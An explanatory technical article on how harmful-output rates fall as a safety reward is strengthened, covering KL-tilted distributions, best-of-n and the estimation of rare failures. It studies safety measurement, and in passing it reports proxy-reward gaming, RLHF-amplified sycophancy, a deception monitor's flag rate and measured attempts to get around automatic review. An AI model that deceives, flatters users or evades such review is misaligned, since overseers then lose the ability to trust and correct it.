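# How residual harmful-output rates depend on the strength of a safety reward

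## What is a safety reward, and what does its strength mean?

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every possible output, including harmful ones such as working instructions for a bomb or an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. To make harmful outputs rarer, developers often train a second model, the grader, to give each output a number called the safety reward, which is higher for outputs the grader rates as safer. They then shift the language model's distribution towards high-scoring outputs, by a little or a lot. This seldom eliminates harmful outputs entirely. Some exact mathematical results and a growing number of measurements show how the rate of remaining harmful outputs depends on the strength of this shift.

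The base model is the model before anyone applies the safety reward. It may already be fine-tuned in other ways. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) start their safety experiments from Zephyr-7B, which had already been fine-tuned on instructional conversations.

### Harm as a probability

Measuring a harmful-output rate requires a prompt and a yes/no judge of harm. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) defines the risk of a prompt as the probability that the judge marks a single output sampled from the model as harmful. This is the harmful-output rate for that prompt, and the rate for a set of prompts is the average over the set. The base model's rate is p0, and the rate after the safety reward is applied is the residual rate.

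The measured harmful-output rate depends heavily on what counts as harmful. Angell and colleagues use the judge from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. It gives each output one of five scores between 0 and 1, and they count an output as harmful if it scores 0.75 or more. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) uses GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to rate responses from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (detailed step-by-step instructions for something illegal or dangerous). A response with "some potentially dangerous information" gets a 3, and whether it counts as harmful depends on the cut-off. The same model may therefore have a rate of 2% under one judge and 4% under another.

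The definition's restriction to a single draw also matters. When Angell and colleagues took one output per request from Llama-3.1-8B, always choosing the most likely next token, 1.6% of 313 harmful requests got a harmful answer. When they sampled 10,000 outputs per request, 74.0% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. That share can be large even when the chance of harm on any single draw is tiny.

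### How people train a grader

Most graders learn from comparisons, because people are bad at giving consistent absolute scores. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed labellers four outputs for the same input and asked them to pick the best. They then fitted a reward function r so that it predicts the choices, on the assumption that labellers pick output i with probability

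exp(r_i) / (exp(r_1) + exp(r_2) + exp(r_3) + exp(r_4)).

With two outputs instead of four, a score difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring one. The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change them.

The same procedure produces a safety grader if the labellers choose the safer output. Monteiro Paes and colleagues trained theirs on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of pairwise safety preferences. One can also train a classifier on labels for single outputs and use the logarithm of its predicted probability that an output is safe as the reward. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023) give this example in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*.

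Either way, the score is a stand-in for the label we care about. Researchers call the ideal score the gold reward and the learned one the proxy reward, and the two differ for several reasons. One is that labellers disagree. On four-way comparisons, where guessing would give 25%, the researchers on Ziegler's team agreed with one another about 60% of the time, and with their hired labellers only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) collects agreement rates of 63% to 77% from later projects. Comparisons also record which response is better but not by how much. If someone prefers a polite refusal to a bomb recipe, and also prefers it to a slightly rude refusal, the two preferences look identical in the data. Monteiro Paes and colleagues argue that the gap between proxy and gold can therefore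 grow without bound even when the grader fits its comparisons perfectly.

Labellers may also reward something other than what the researchers wanted. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to summarise news articles, and it copied whole sentences 98% of the time. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time, quite possibly because copied sentences are quick to check for accuracy. In safety, the corresponding error is a harmful output that the grader accepts, which *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) calls a false acceptance.

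### The price of moving away from the base model

Maximising the score and nothing else would ruin the model. As Korbak and colleagues point out, the distribution with the highest expected reward puts all its probability on the single top-scoring output, and it would do so even if the reward were perfect. With a safety reward, that output could easily be one stock refusal. Developers therefore charge a price for moving away from the base model, and they measure the distance as KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). Writing π₀ for the base distribution and π for the new one, it is

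KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ),

where the sum runs over all outputs y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Take a model with only two outputs, one harmful and one safe, and let the base model produce the harmful one 10% of the time. A new model that produces it 1% of the time lies at a distance of

0.01 · ln(0.01/0.10) + 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.90) = −0.023 + 0.094 = 0.071 nats.

Removing the harmful output completely would take ln(1/0.90), or 0.105 nats, while producing it every time would take ln(1/0.10), or 2.303 nats. Suppressing a rare output therefore takes much less divergence than making it the norm. KL divergence is also asymmetric, so swapping the two models in the formula would change the first distance from 0.071 to 0.144 nats.

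The usual objective is then expected reward minus the price:

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π₀),

where E is the average over outputs drawn from π, and β is the KL coefficient. A large β keeps the model close to home, and a small one lets the reward reshape it. It is convenient to work with the inverse, s = 1/β, and to call that the strength.

This objective has an exact solution, the tilted distribution:

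π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(s · r(y)) / Z.

Here Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets it out. Solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β · ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β · ln Z, and put that into the objective. The terms in π₀ cancel and leave

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π and π* are the same distribution, so π* is optimal.

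The KL-penalised method for training language models on human preferences goes back to Ziegler and colleagues, who took the KL constraint from earlier work by Jaques and colleagues. Korbak and colleagues later interpreted its solution as Bayesian inference, with the base model as the prior and exp(s · r) as the evidence.

That reading gives s a concrete meaning when r is the logarithm of the probability that an output is safe. At s = 1, exp(s · r) is that probability, and the tilted distribution is the base model conditioned on the verdict "safe". At s = 3, exp(s · r) is the probability cubed, which is equivalent to conditioning on three independent verdicts of "safe".

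### Tilting four outputs by hand

Suppose a prompt asks for something dangerous and the model has only four possible outputs. The base probabilities and rewards below are invented. The strength is s = 2, so β is 0.5.

| Output | Base probability | Reward r | exp(2r) | Product | Tilted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | 0.50 | 1.0 | 7.389 | 3.695 | 0.792 |
| General safety advice | 0.30 | 0.5 | 2.718 | 0.815 | 0.175 |
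| Partial instructions (harmful) | 0.15 | 0.0 | 1.000 | 0.150 | 0.032 |
| Full instructions (harmful) | 0.05 | −1.0 | 0.135 | 0.007 | 0.001 |

We multiply each output's base probability by exp(2r). The four products sum to Z = 4.667, and dividing each by Z gives the last column. The harmful-output rate falls from p0 = 20% to a residual 3.4%, and the tilted distribution is 0.215 nats from the base model.

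Partial instructions keep a reward factor of 1 but still become much rarer, because the outputs that scored higher now have most of the probability. The tilt determines the ratio between the probabilities of two outputs. Full instructions were a third as likely as partial ones in the base model. Their scores differ by 1, which multiplies the ratio by exp(−2), so full instructions end up about one twenty-second as likely as partial ones. Neither probability reaches exactly zero at any finite s.

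The tilt scores higher on the objective than two alternatives, as the optimum must. Its expected reward is 0.878, and subtracting the distance penalty of 0.5 × 0.215 gives a score of 0.770. Staying at the base model scores 0.600. Refusing every time earns the full reward of 1 but is 0.693 nats from the base model, so it scores 0.653.

### Best-of-n and the three dials

This arithmetic is impossible for real models because nobody can list every possible text. Developers can instead train the model towards the tilted distribution, or leave the model unchanged and work with its samples. The simplest sampling method is best-of-n, which draws n outputs independently from the base model, scores them all with the grader, and returns the one with the highest score. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) defines it this way and notes that n = 1 is the base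 model.

In the four-output example, best-of-2 returns something harmful only when both draws are harmful, which happens with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. This is close to the rate from the tilt at s = 2, but best-of-n depends only on how the grader ranks the outputs, not on the size of the scores. If the grader gave full instructions a score of −50 instead of −1, the tilted distribution would change but the best-of-2 distribution would not.

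Soft best-of-n, described in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026), uses both numbers. It draws n outputs, then picks one at random with probabilities proportional to exp(s · r).

A third number enters when safety is one reward among several. Nobody wants a model that only refuses, so developers commonly add a helpfulness reward to the safety reward:

r = r_help + w · r_safe.

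The safety weight w is how many points of helpfulness one point of safety is worth. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), for example, compares training methods at several weights on BeaverTails, a dataset in which people compared pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. Other papers set the weight indirectly by limiting the expected safety cost and calibrating the combined reward so that outputs stay within that limit.

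Papers use "stronger" safety reward to mean an increase in any one of s, n and w, but the three have different effects. In the tilted distribution, the safety score is multiplied by s · w and the helpfulness score by s alone. Raising w therefore strengthens safety at the expense of helpfulness, whereas raising s strengthens both relative to the base model. Some papers use weights that sum to one, with v on safety and 1 − v on helpfulness. To describe the same distribution in our notation, w is v/(1 − v) and the strength s must be replaced by s · (1 − v).

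### Converting between papers

Researchers use β and λ both for the coefficient on the KL divergence and for its inverse, a multiplier on the reward. A λ of 0.1 therefore means a strength of 10 in Monteiro Paes and colleagues but 0.1 in Mudgal and colleagues. Wang and colleagues use λ for the KL coefficient in their introduction and β for the reward multiplier after that. Yang and colleagues instead fix a budget of KL divergence and solve for the exponent that uses it up.

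| Work | Symbol | What it multiplies | Strength s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | β | KL divergence | 1/β |
| Korbak and colleagues | β | KL divergence | 1/β |
| Monteiro Paes and colleagues | λ | KL divergence | 1/λ |
| Mudgal and colleagues | λ | reward | λ |
| Wang and colleagues (main formulas) | β | reward | β |
| Yang and colleagues | α | reward, in the exponent | α |

The conversion is less exact for Mudgal and colleagues than for the others, because they use a forecast of the final reward to tilt the choice of each token, rather than tilting the distribution over whole outputs.

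Even a correct conversion does not make two values of s comparable, because s depends on the units of the reward. Doubling every score and halving s leaves the tilted distribution unchanged. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their reward to have a variance of 1 over the base model's outputs, then used β = 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts, which are strengths of 10 and about 33. On that scale, when one output's reward is one standard deviation higher than another's, s = 10 multiplies the odds in its favor by exp(10), or roughly 22,000. If the reward's standard deviation were a tenth as large, the same s would multiply those odds by about 2.7.

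The value of β also does not determine how far a trained model moves from the base model. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences from the base model. In some experiments, they instead adjusted β during training to reach a chosen KL divergence, 10 nats for a positive-sentiment task and 6 nats for a vivid-description task.

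## How fast should harmful outputs disappear as the reward is strengthened?

In the simplest case, the odds of a harmful output fall exponentially as the reward is strengthened. This assumes that the grader scores safe outputs above harmful ones by a fixed margin and that the model reaches the tilted distribution. Real graders and training runs violate both assumptions to some degree. The formulas here apply to a single prompt, and an average over many prompts can behave differently.

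### The odds of harm

The odds of harm are the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm, so a rate of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. Odds are more convenient than rates here because the rescaling constant Z cancels out.

The tilt multiplies each output's probability by exp(s · r). Before rescaling, the harmful outputs therefore have a total weight of p0 · E[exp(s · r) | harmful], where the average runs over the base model's harmful outputs. The safe outputs have a total weight of (1 − p0) · E[exp(s · r) | safe]. Write p(s) for the residual rate at strength s. If we divide the first weight by the second and take logarithms, we get

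ln( p(s) / (1 − p(s)) ) = ln( p0 / (1 − p0) ) + ln E[exp(s · r) | harmful] − ln E[exp(s · r) | safe].

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove the corresponding formula for the rate itself, which holds for any yes-or-no property of an output. They study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, under reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and they write β for the strength. We rearranged their formula to get the log-odds version, and we calculated the numbers below.

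The formula reproduces the earlier example with four outputs. At s = 2, exp(s · r) averages 0.784 over the harmful outputs and 5.637 over the safe ones. The base odds were 0.25, so the new odds are 0.25 × 0.784 / 5.637 = 0.0348, a rate of 3.4%.

Now suppose every safe output scores exactly D points more than every harmful one. Then E[exp(s · r) | safe] is exp(sD) times as large as E[exp(s · r) | harmful], and the formula shrinks to

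odds at strength s = base odds × exp(−sD).

The same result holds under the weaker condition that the harmful scores have the same distribution as the safe scores, shifted down by D. Some harmful outputs can then score above some safe ones, and the odds of a harmful output are still multiplied by exactly exp(−sD).

In the table, D = 1, all safe outputs have the same score, and all harmful outputs share a different score. The table covers one prompt that the base model usually handles safely and one that it almost always answers harmfully.

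| Strength s | Residual rate, p0 = 10% | KL divergence (nats) | Residual rate, p0 = 99% | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0 | 99% | 0 |
| 1 | 3.9% | 0.026 | 97.3% | 0.010 |
| 2 | 1.5% | 0.061 | 93.1% | 0.077 |
| 5 | 0.075% | 0.101 | 40.0% | 2.09 |
| 10 | 0.0005% | 0.105 | 0.45% | 4.56 |

A gap of one point is modest and corresponds to the 73% labeller preference described earlier. Yet at s = 10, the first prompt gets a harmful answer only about once in 200,000 draws.

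By the same formula, the strength s needed to reach a target rate is the base log-odds minus the target log-odds, divided by D. When D = 1, reducing the rate to one in a million takes s = 11.6 from a base rate of 10% and s = 18.4 from 99%. Once the rate is low, each further tenfold reduction requires another 2.3/D of strength. Doubling the gap D halves the required strength, as long as nothing else about the grader's scores changes.

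### When the curve is straight

People usually plot small rates on a logarithmic axis, where exponential decay is a straight line. The slope of that plot has a simple form. The residual rate is p0 · E[exp(s · r) | harmful] / Z, and both the numerator's average and Z depend on s. Differentiating the logarithm of such an average gives a mean reward, computed with the weights exp(s · r). The result is

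d ln p(s) / ds = E_s[r | harmful] − E_s[r],

where E_s denotes an average over the tilted distribution at strength s. In words, the slope is the mean reward among the harmful outputs that remain, minus the mean reward among all outputs. It follows from a lemma of Shapira and colleagues, who show that the average of any bounded quantity changes with s at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward under the tilted distribution. Apply that to a variable that is 1 for harmful outputs and 0 for safe ones, divide by p(s), and you have the slope.

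The overall mean is itself a blend of the harmful and safe means, so we can rewrite the slope as

d ln p(s) / ds = −(1 − p(s)) · G(s),

where G(s) is the mean reward of safe outputs minus the mean reward of harmful ones, again under the tilted distribution. The log of the rate is therefore close to a straight line when harm is already rare and the gap G(s) stays constant.

With p0 = 10% and a constant gap of 1, the slope starts at −0.90 and reaches −0.985 by s = 2, so the plot looks straight almost from the beginning. With p0 = 99%, the slope starts at −0.01. Raising s from 0 to 2 lowers the rate only from 99% to 93%, but raising it from 8 to 10 cuts the rate by a factor of seven. Someone who tested only small values of s on this prompt might conclude that the safety reward doesn't work.

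Plotting the log-odds instead of the log of the rate removes this problem, because the slope is then −G(s) at any base rate. A constant gap therefore gives a straight line from a rate of 99% down.

The gap can change with s, though. Its rate of change is the variance of the safe scores minus the variance of the harmful scores, so the line bends when the variances differ. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which a few very high scores eventually reverse the direction of the change. In the four-output example, the gap is 1.06 at s = 0 and 0.95 at s = 2, and it approaches 1 as s grows. This limit is the top safe score minus the top harmful score, because at high strength the tilt leaves almost all of each group's probability on its top-scoring output.

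Averaging over prompts bends the curve as well, even when every prompt follows its own straight line. If every prompt in a test set has p0 = 10%, and half have a gap of 1 and half a gap of 0.2, the average rate is 2.0% at s = 5 and 0.74% at s = 10. If all the prompts had a gap of 1, those rates would be 0.075% and 0.0005%. At high strength, the prompts with the small gap account for nearly all the remaining harm. A flattening curve on a benchmark could therefore mean that the grader has reached its limits, or just that some prompts respond more slowly than others, and only the rates for individual prompts can distinguish the two.

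### The price of removing all harm

As in the four-output example, no finite strength brings the residual rate to zero. If every score lies between a and b, the tilt can divide the odds of harm by at most exp(s(b − a)), which sets a minimum residual rate. For scores between 0 and 1, the table above shows these minimum rates. For example, at p0 = 10% and s = 10, no grader on that scale could reduce the rate below 0.0005%. Developers could reduce the rate to zero by giving harmful outputs a score of minus infinity, which amounts to filtering them out, but the grader would then have to recognise every harmful output.

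Removing all harm would nevertheless be cheap in KL divergence. The cheapest way to do it is to delete the harmful outputs and scale up all the safe ones by the same factor, 1/(1 − p0). The logarithm of the ratio between new and old probabilities is then the same for every output that remains, and the divergence is

KL = −ln(1 − p0).

Call this distribution π_safe. No other distribution without harmful outputs has a smaller KL divergence from π₀. For any such distribution π, KL(π‖π₀) = KL(π‖π_safe) − ln(1 − p0), and KL(π‖π_safe) can't be negative. We derived this ourselves, extending the earlier calculation for a model with two outputs to any number of outputs.

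Removing all harmful outputs requires a KL divergence from the original model of 0.105 nats when p0 is 10%, 0.693 when it is 50%, and 4.6 when it is 99%. Even the largest of these is below the 6 to 10 nats that Ziegler and colleagues allowed for changes of style, so the hard part is identifying which outputs are harmful.

Most of the increase in KL divergence also comes early. At p0 = 10%, the tilted distribution in the table has reached 96% of the full 0.105 nats by s = 5, when about one output in 1,300 is still harmful. Reducing the harmful-output rate by a further factor of 148 adds less than 0.005 nats, so a developer who watches only the KL divergence would hardly notice the difference between the two models.

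The KL divergence from the base model needed to eliminate harmful outputs depends on how the harm is distributed across prompts. Suppose the base model is perfectly safe on nine prompts out of ten and harmful 99% of the time on the tenth. Eliminating harmful outputs then takes 4.6 nats on the tenth prompt and none on the others, an average of 0.46 nats per prompt. If every prompt instead had the average harmful rate of 9.9%, it would take 0.104 nats per prompt.

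A real safety reward also changes the relative probabilities of the safe outputs, which adds divergence without removing harm. In the four-output example, removing all harm would take 0.223 nats. The tilt at s = 2 uses nearly as much, 0.215 nats, but leaves a residual rate of 3.4%. Only 0.123 nats came from shifting probability from the harmful group to the safe one. The other 0.092 came from changes within the groups, mainly towards plain refusals and away from general safety advice.

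Yang and colleagues prove that, for any KL budget, only the tilted distribution that uses the whole budget achieves the highest expected reward. This distribution also has the lowest harmful-output rate possible within the budget if the reward has one value for all safe outputs and a lower one for all harmful outputs. If the grader also scores some safe outputs above others, the highest expected reward comes partly from favoring those outputs, so the harmful-output rate may not be the lowest possible.

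### Predicting the rate from base-model samples

The log-odds formula contains only averages over the base model's outputs, so a developer can in principle predict the residual rate at any strength before training anything.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let r be the reward that shapes the tilted distribution and r′ any other score we want to track. In our notation, their result is

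E_s[r′] − E_0[r′] = Cov( r′, exp(s · r) / Z ),

where the covariance is over outputs of the base model. It measures whether outputs with a high r′ tend to be the ones that the tilt makes more likely. The proof takes two lines. The mean of r′ under the tilted distribution is E_0[r′ · exp(s · r)] / Z, and subtracting E_0[r′] leaves a covariance because Z is the mean of exp(s · r).

They use the identity mainly to compare learned rewards with ideal ones. To get a harmful-output rate, let r′ be h, which is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a safe one. The mean of h is the probability of harm, so

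p(s) = p0 + Cov( h, exp(s · r) ) / Z.

Shapira and colleagues state the identity directly for measures of bad behaviour, and for a yes-or-no measure they simplify it to

p(s) − p0 = p0 · (1 − p0) · ( E[exp(s · r) | harmful] − E[exp(s · r) | safe] ) / Z.

For a small reward strength s, the tilt changes the harmful-output rate by approximately −s · p0 · (1 − p0) · G(0), where p0 is the starting rate and G(0) is the starting gap. With a gap of 1, a strength of 0.1 lowers a 50% rate by about 2.5 percentage points, a 10% rate by 0.9, and a 99% rate by only 0.1. The factor p0 · (1 − p0) is largest at p0 = 50% and is zero at 0% and 100%, so the tilt won't make a model start producing a kind of output it never produces or stop producing one it always produces.

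To use this on a real model, we draw n outputs from the base model. A judge labels each one harmful or safe, and the grader gives each output i a score r_i. We then weight output i by exp(s · r_i). The estimated residual rate is the total weight of the harmful outputs divided by the total weight of all the outputs. After a little algebra, this is the estimator of Monteiro Paes and colleagues with h in place of the second reward. The same labelled sample works for every value of s, so one batch of outputs is enough to predict the whole curve.

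The sign of the covariance also matters, because the tilt makes harm more common if harmful outputs tend to get larger weights than safe ones. Shapira and colleagues tested this kind of prediction on sycophancy. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply, and generated 128 responses to each, half with an instruction to agree with the user and half with an instruction to be accurate. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses the higher mean score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. They then applied best-of-n to samples from a different model. Sycophancy increased with n on the prompts where agreement scored higher and decreased on the others. The two instructions may have produced different writing styles, which could account for part of the score gap. The experiment checked only the direction of the change, so it doesn't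 show that the identity predicts the size of a residual rate in practice.

### Why the estimate fails at high strength

As s grows, the weights exp(s · r_i) become more unequal. Eventually the top-scoring output in the sample has nearly all the weight, so the estimated rate is close to 100% if that output is harmful and close to 0% otherwise, even though the true rate could be anywhere in between.

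A strong tilt favours outputs that a modest sample doesn't contain. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. At s = 4, the tilted distribution is centred four standard deviations above the base model's mean, and only about one in 30,000 of the base model's outputs score that high. A sample of 1,000 will usually contain none of these outputs, so we can't use it to estimate what fraction of them are harmful.

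The residual rate is harder to estimate when harmful outputs are rare. If the base rate is 0.1%, a sample of 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of containing no harmful outputs, in which case the estimated residual rate is zero at every strength, including s = 0. Even a sample with a few harmful outputs can give a misleading estimate, because at high strength most of the remaining harm comes from the highest-scoring harmful outputs, which are even rarer.

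Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested their estimators on reward gain and KL divergence at strengths from 0.2 to 20, but not on harmful-output rates. The reward-gain estimate typically settled with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt, though it settled more slowly at high strength. They found that with 10 or 100 samples, the estimated curve of reward against KL divergence is too low and ends too early.

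Our explanation for the early stop is that their estimate of the KL divergence can't exceed ln n, where n is the number of samples. The estimate equals the divergence between the weighted sample and the same sample with equal weights, which reaches ln n only when one output has all the weight. This limit is 2.3 nats for 10 samples, 6.9 for 1,000 and 9.21 for 10,000. Their curve for the safety task, computed from 10,000 samples per prompt, ends at 9.14 nats. When an estimated divergence gets close to ln n, very few outputs hold nearly all the weight, so the predicted harmful-output rate at that strength can't be trusted.

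Agreement between estimates of reward gain at 1,000 and 10,000 samples doesn't show that the estimated rate of harmful outputs is accurate. A mean reward can be accurate to two decimal places while the estimated probability of a one-in-a-million output is wrong by orders of magnitude.

### Reward gain follows different rules

Much of the theory about stronger rewards concerns the expected reward, and it is tempting to apply its formulas to harm. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the gain in expected reward at strength s is exactly

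E_s[r] − E_0[r] = ( KL(π*‖π₀) + KL(π₀‖π*) ) / s.

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence, which is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions. The derivation starts from ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) = s · r(y) − ln Z. Averaging over the tilted distribution gives KL(π*‖π₀) = s · E_s[r] − ln Z, and averaging over the base model gives −KL(π₀‖π*) = s · E_0[r] − ln Z. Subtracting the second equation from the first eliminates Z. In the four-output example, the two divergences are 0.215 and 0.340 nats, and half their sum is 0.278, which equals the rise in expected reward from 0.600 to 0.878.

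An older rule puts the gain in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. It began as an empirical pattern in experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Bai and colleagues. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models*, shows that it is an upper bound,

E_π[r] − E_0[r] ≤ √( 2σ² · KL(π‖π₀) ),

when the base model's rewards are sub-Gaussian, meaning that very high and very low scores are no more common than a bell curve with variance σ² would allow. The bound applies to any new distribution π, so a better training algorithm can't beat it. Only a base model with more frequent extreme scores could.

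We can derive the bound from the objective in the previous section. Its maximum is β · ln Z, so every π satisfies E_π[r] ≤ KL(π‖π₀)/s + (ln Z)/s for every positive s. For sub-Gaussian rewards, ln Z is at most s · E_0[r] + s²σ²/2. The gain is therefore at most KL/s + sσ²/2, which equals the bound when s = √(2 · KL)/σ.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues write that their result "disproves" the square-root scaling, which seems too strong to us. If the rewards follow a bell curve with variance σ², a tilt of strength s raises their mean by sσ², and the KL divergence is s²σ²/2 in either direction. The Jeffreys formula and the square-root formula then both give a gain of sσ². Their result is more general because it holds for any distribution of rewards, and it gives the exact gain, while the older rule gives only an upper bound. But it is compatible with the square-root pattern that earlier experiments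 found.

Neither formula predicts the harmful-output rate. Suppose harmful and safe outputs have the same bell-shaped distribution of scores, perhaps because the grader responds only to politeness. Then the expected reward rises with the square root of the KL divergence, as both formulas predict, but the harmful-output rate stays at p0 no matter how strong the reward is.

The harmful-output rate can also fall sharply while the average reward barely changes. In the table with p0 = 10% and D = 1, raising s from 5 to 10 increases the reward gain from 0.0993 to 0.1000, less than 1%, but cuts the harmful-output rate by a factor of 148. Once harmful outputs are rare, they have almost no effect on the average reward, so you can't tell from the average whether the rate is one in a thousand or one in a million.

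A method can therefore achieve nearly the best possible reward and still produce harmful outputs much more often than the optimum. Yang and colleagues prove that if a method stays within the KL budget and its expected reward is within ε of the optimum, its distribution is within s · ε nats of the tilted one. In the same example at s = 10, a model that produces harmful outputs 0.1% of the time is within the KL budget and has an expected reward only 0.001 below the optimum, so it is less than 0.01 nats from the tilted distribution. Yet its harmful-output rate is about 200 times the tilted distribution's rate of 0.0005%.

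## Do measured rates follow the prediction, and how are very small rates estimated?

If the gap between safe and harmful scores stays constant, the log-odds of harm should fall along a straight line as the safety reward's strength, s, increases. Testing this requires measuring the rate of harmful outputs at several strengths, but at high strength these outputs are often too rare to count directly. Researchers have developed several ways to estimate such small rates, and some of the resulting curves are roughly straight over several powers of ten. However, these curves come from mixing two models, not from varying the strength of a safety reward, so they support the prediction only indirectly.

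### What a count can tell you

Suppose we sample N outputs and none is harmful. If the true rate is p, this happens with probability (1 − p)^N. Setting that probability to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is about 3/N. So 3,000 clean outputs only show that the rate is probably below 0.1%, and lowering the limit to one in a million takes three million clean outputs.

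Some papers give a slightly higher limit for the same data. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error on each side. With no failures, the interval's upper end is about 3.7/N.

Estimating a rate takes more samples than bounding it. For rare failures, the relative standard error is roughly one over the square root of the number of failures, so with 100 failures the standard error is about 10% of the estimated rate. Ten failures in 10,000 outputs give a 95% interval from 0.048% to 0.18%. In the earlier example with p0 = 10% and a gap of 1, the residual rate at s = 10 was 0.0005%, so we would need about 20 million outputs to see 100 failures.

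Small rates still matter because models produce so many outputs. If each of m independent outputs is harmful with probability p, the chance of at least one harmful output is 1 − (1 − p)^m. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that at p = 1%, this chance is about 60% after 90 outputs. If p is one in a million, a million outputs contain one harmful output on average, and the chance of at least one is 63%. Angell and colleagues use the same example but approximate the chance as m · p, which gives 1 here because the approximation is accurate only when m · p is well below 1.

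The average rate across prompts isn't enough to predict what happens when someone repeats a single prompt. Suppose 100 prompts have an average rate of 1%. If every prompt has a rate of 1%, repeating a randomly chosen prompt 90 times has about a 60% chance of producing at least one harmful output. If one prompt always produces harmful output and the other 99 never do, the chance is only 1%.

Real prompts vary a lot. Angell and colleagues made the comparison described earlier, between one output and 10,000, on four models besides Llama-3.1-8B.

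| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one greedy output | Requests with at least one, 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The ranking of the models can depend on the number of samples. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but after about 1,000 samples per request, it had given harmful answers to more.

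### The rates developers publish

Developers publish some of these measurements in system cards, the reports that accompany a new model. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports that, overall, 98.76% (±0.29 percentage points) of responses to requests that violate its usage policy were harmless, a harmful-output rate of 1.24%. For the later Claude Opus 4.5, the commentary *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety* quotes 99.78% and calls the test saturated, though about one response in 450 was still harmful. *Section 8*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview card, reports 97.84% for that model, 1.4 percentage points below Claude Opus 4.6.

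We can't read these numbers as a steady trend because the tests changed. Anthropic added policy areas and replaced some prompts for Opus 4.1, and it changed the categories again for Mythos Preview.

OpenAI has published rates for other kinds of failure. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, cite its card for o1, where a deception monitor flagged 0.17% of responses to 100,000 synthetic prompts. That is about 170 responses, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.14% to 0.20%. The paper also cites a separate study that found no cases of misgrading in 2,800 runs of a version of o4-mini. By the 3/N rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.1%.

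The reported rate of attempts by GPT-6 Astra to get around an automatic review is 0.0%. How reassuring this is depends on the number of samples. Finding no attempts in 300 samples would be compatible with a true rate of 1%, and finding none in 30,000 with a rate of 0.01%. OpenAI cautions in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

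Each of these rates describes one finished model, so it gives at most one point on a curve of rate against strength. Comparing successive models doesn't give the slope, because they also differ in size, training data and training method. To measure the slope, a developer would have to train the same base model at several values of s and publish the rate for each.

### Sampling from a less safe model

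Importance sampling can estimate a small rate with fewer samples than sampling from the tested model directly. We draw outputs from a different model, the proposal, which produces harm more often. We then weight each harmful output y by p(y)/q(y), where p(y) is its probability under the tested model and q(y) is its probability under the proposal. The sum of these weights divided by the total number of samples estimates the rate correctly on average, as long as the proposal can produce every harmful output that the tested model can.

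For example, suppose the true rate is one in 10,000 and half of the proposal's outputs are harmful. Then 500 samples from the proposal contain about 250 harmful outputs with an average weight of 0.0002, and the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001. If the weights are all about equal, the standard error is less than 5% of the estimate. A direct sample of 500 outputs would contain no harmful outputs 95% of the time.

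Angell and colleagues build the proposal by activation steering. They take the difference between a model's average internal activations on harmful and on safe examples, and add a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes. Strong steering makes harmful outputs more common, but it also produces text the original model would almost never write, so a few outputs end up with most of the weight. To limit this, they mix the steered model's token probabilities with the original's, or switch to the original model after the first few tokens. They use a tenth of the requests to choose the steering strength, the mix and the switching point.

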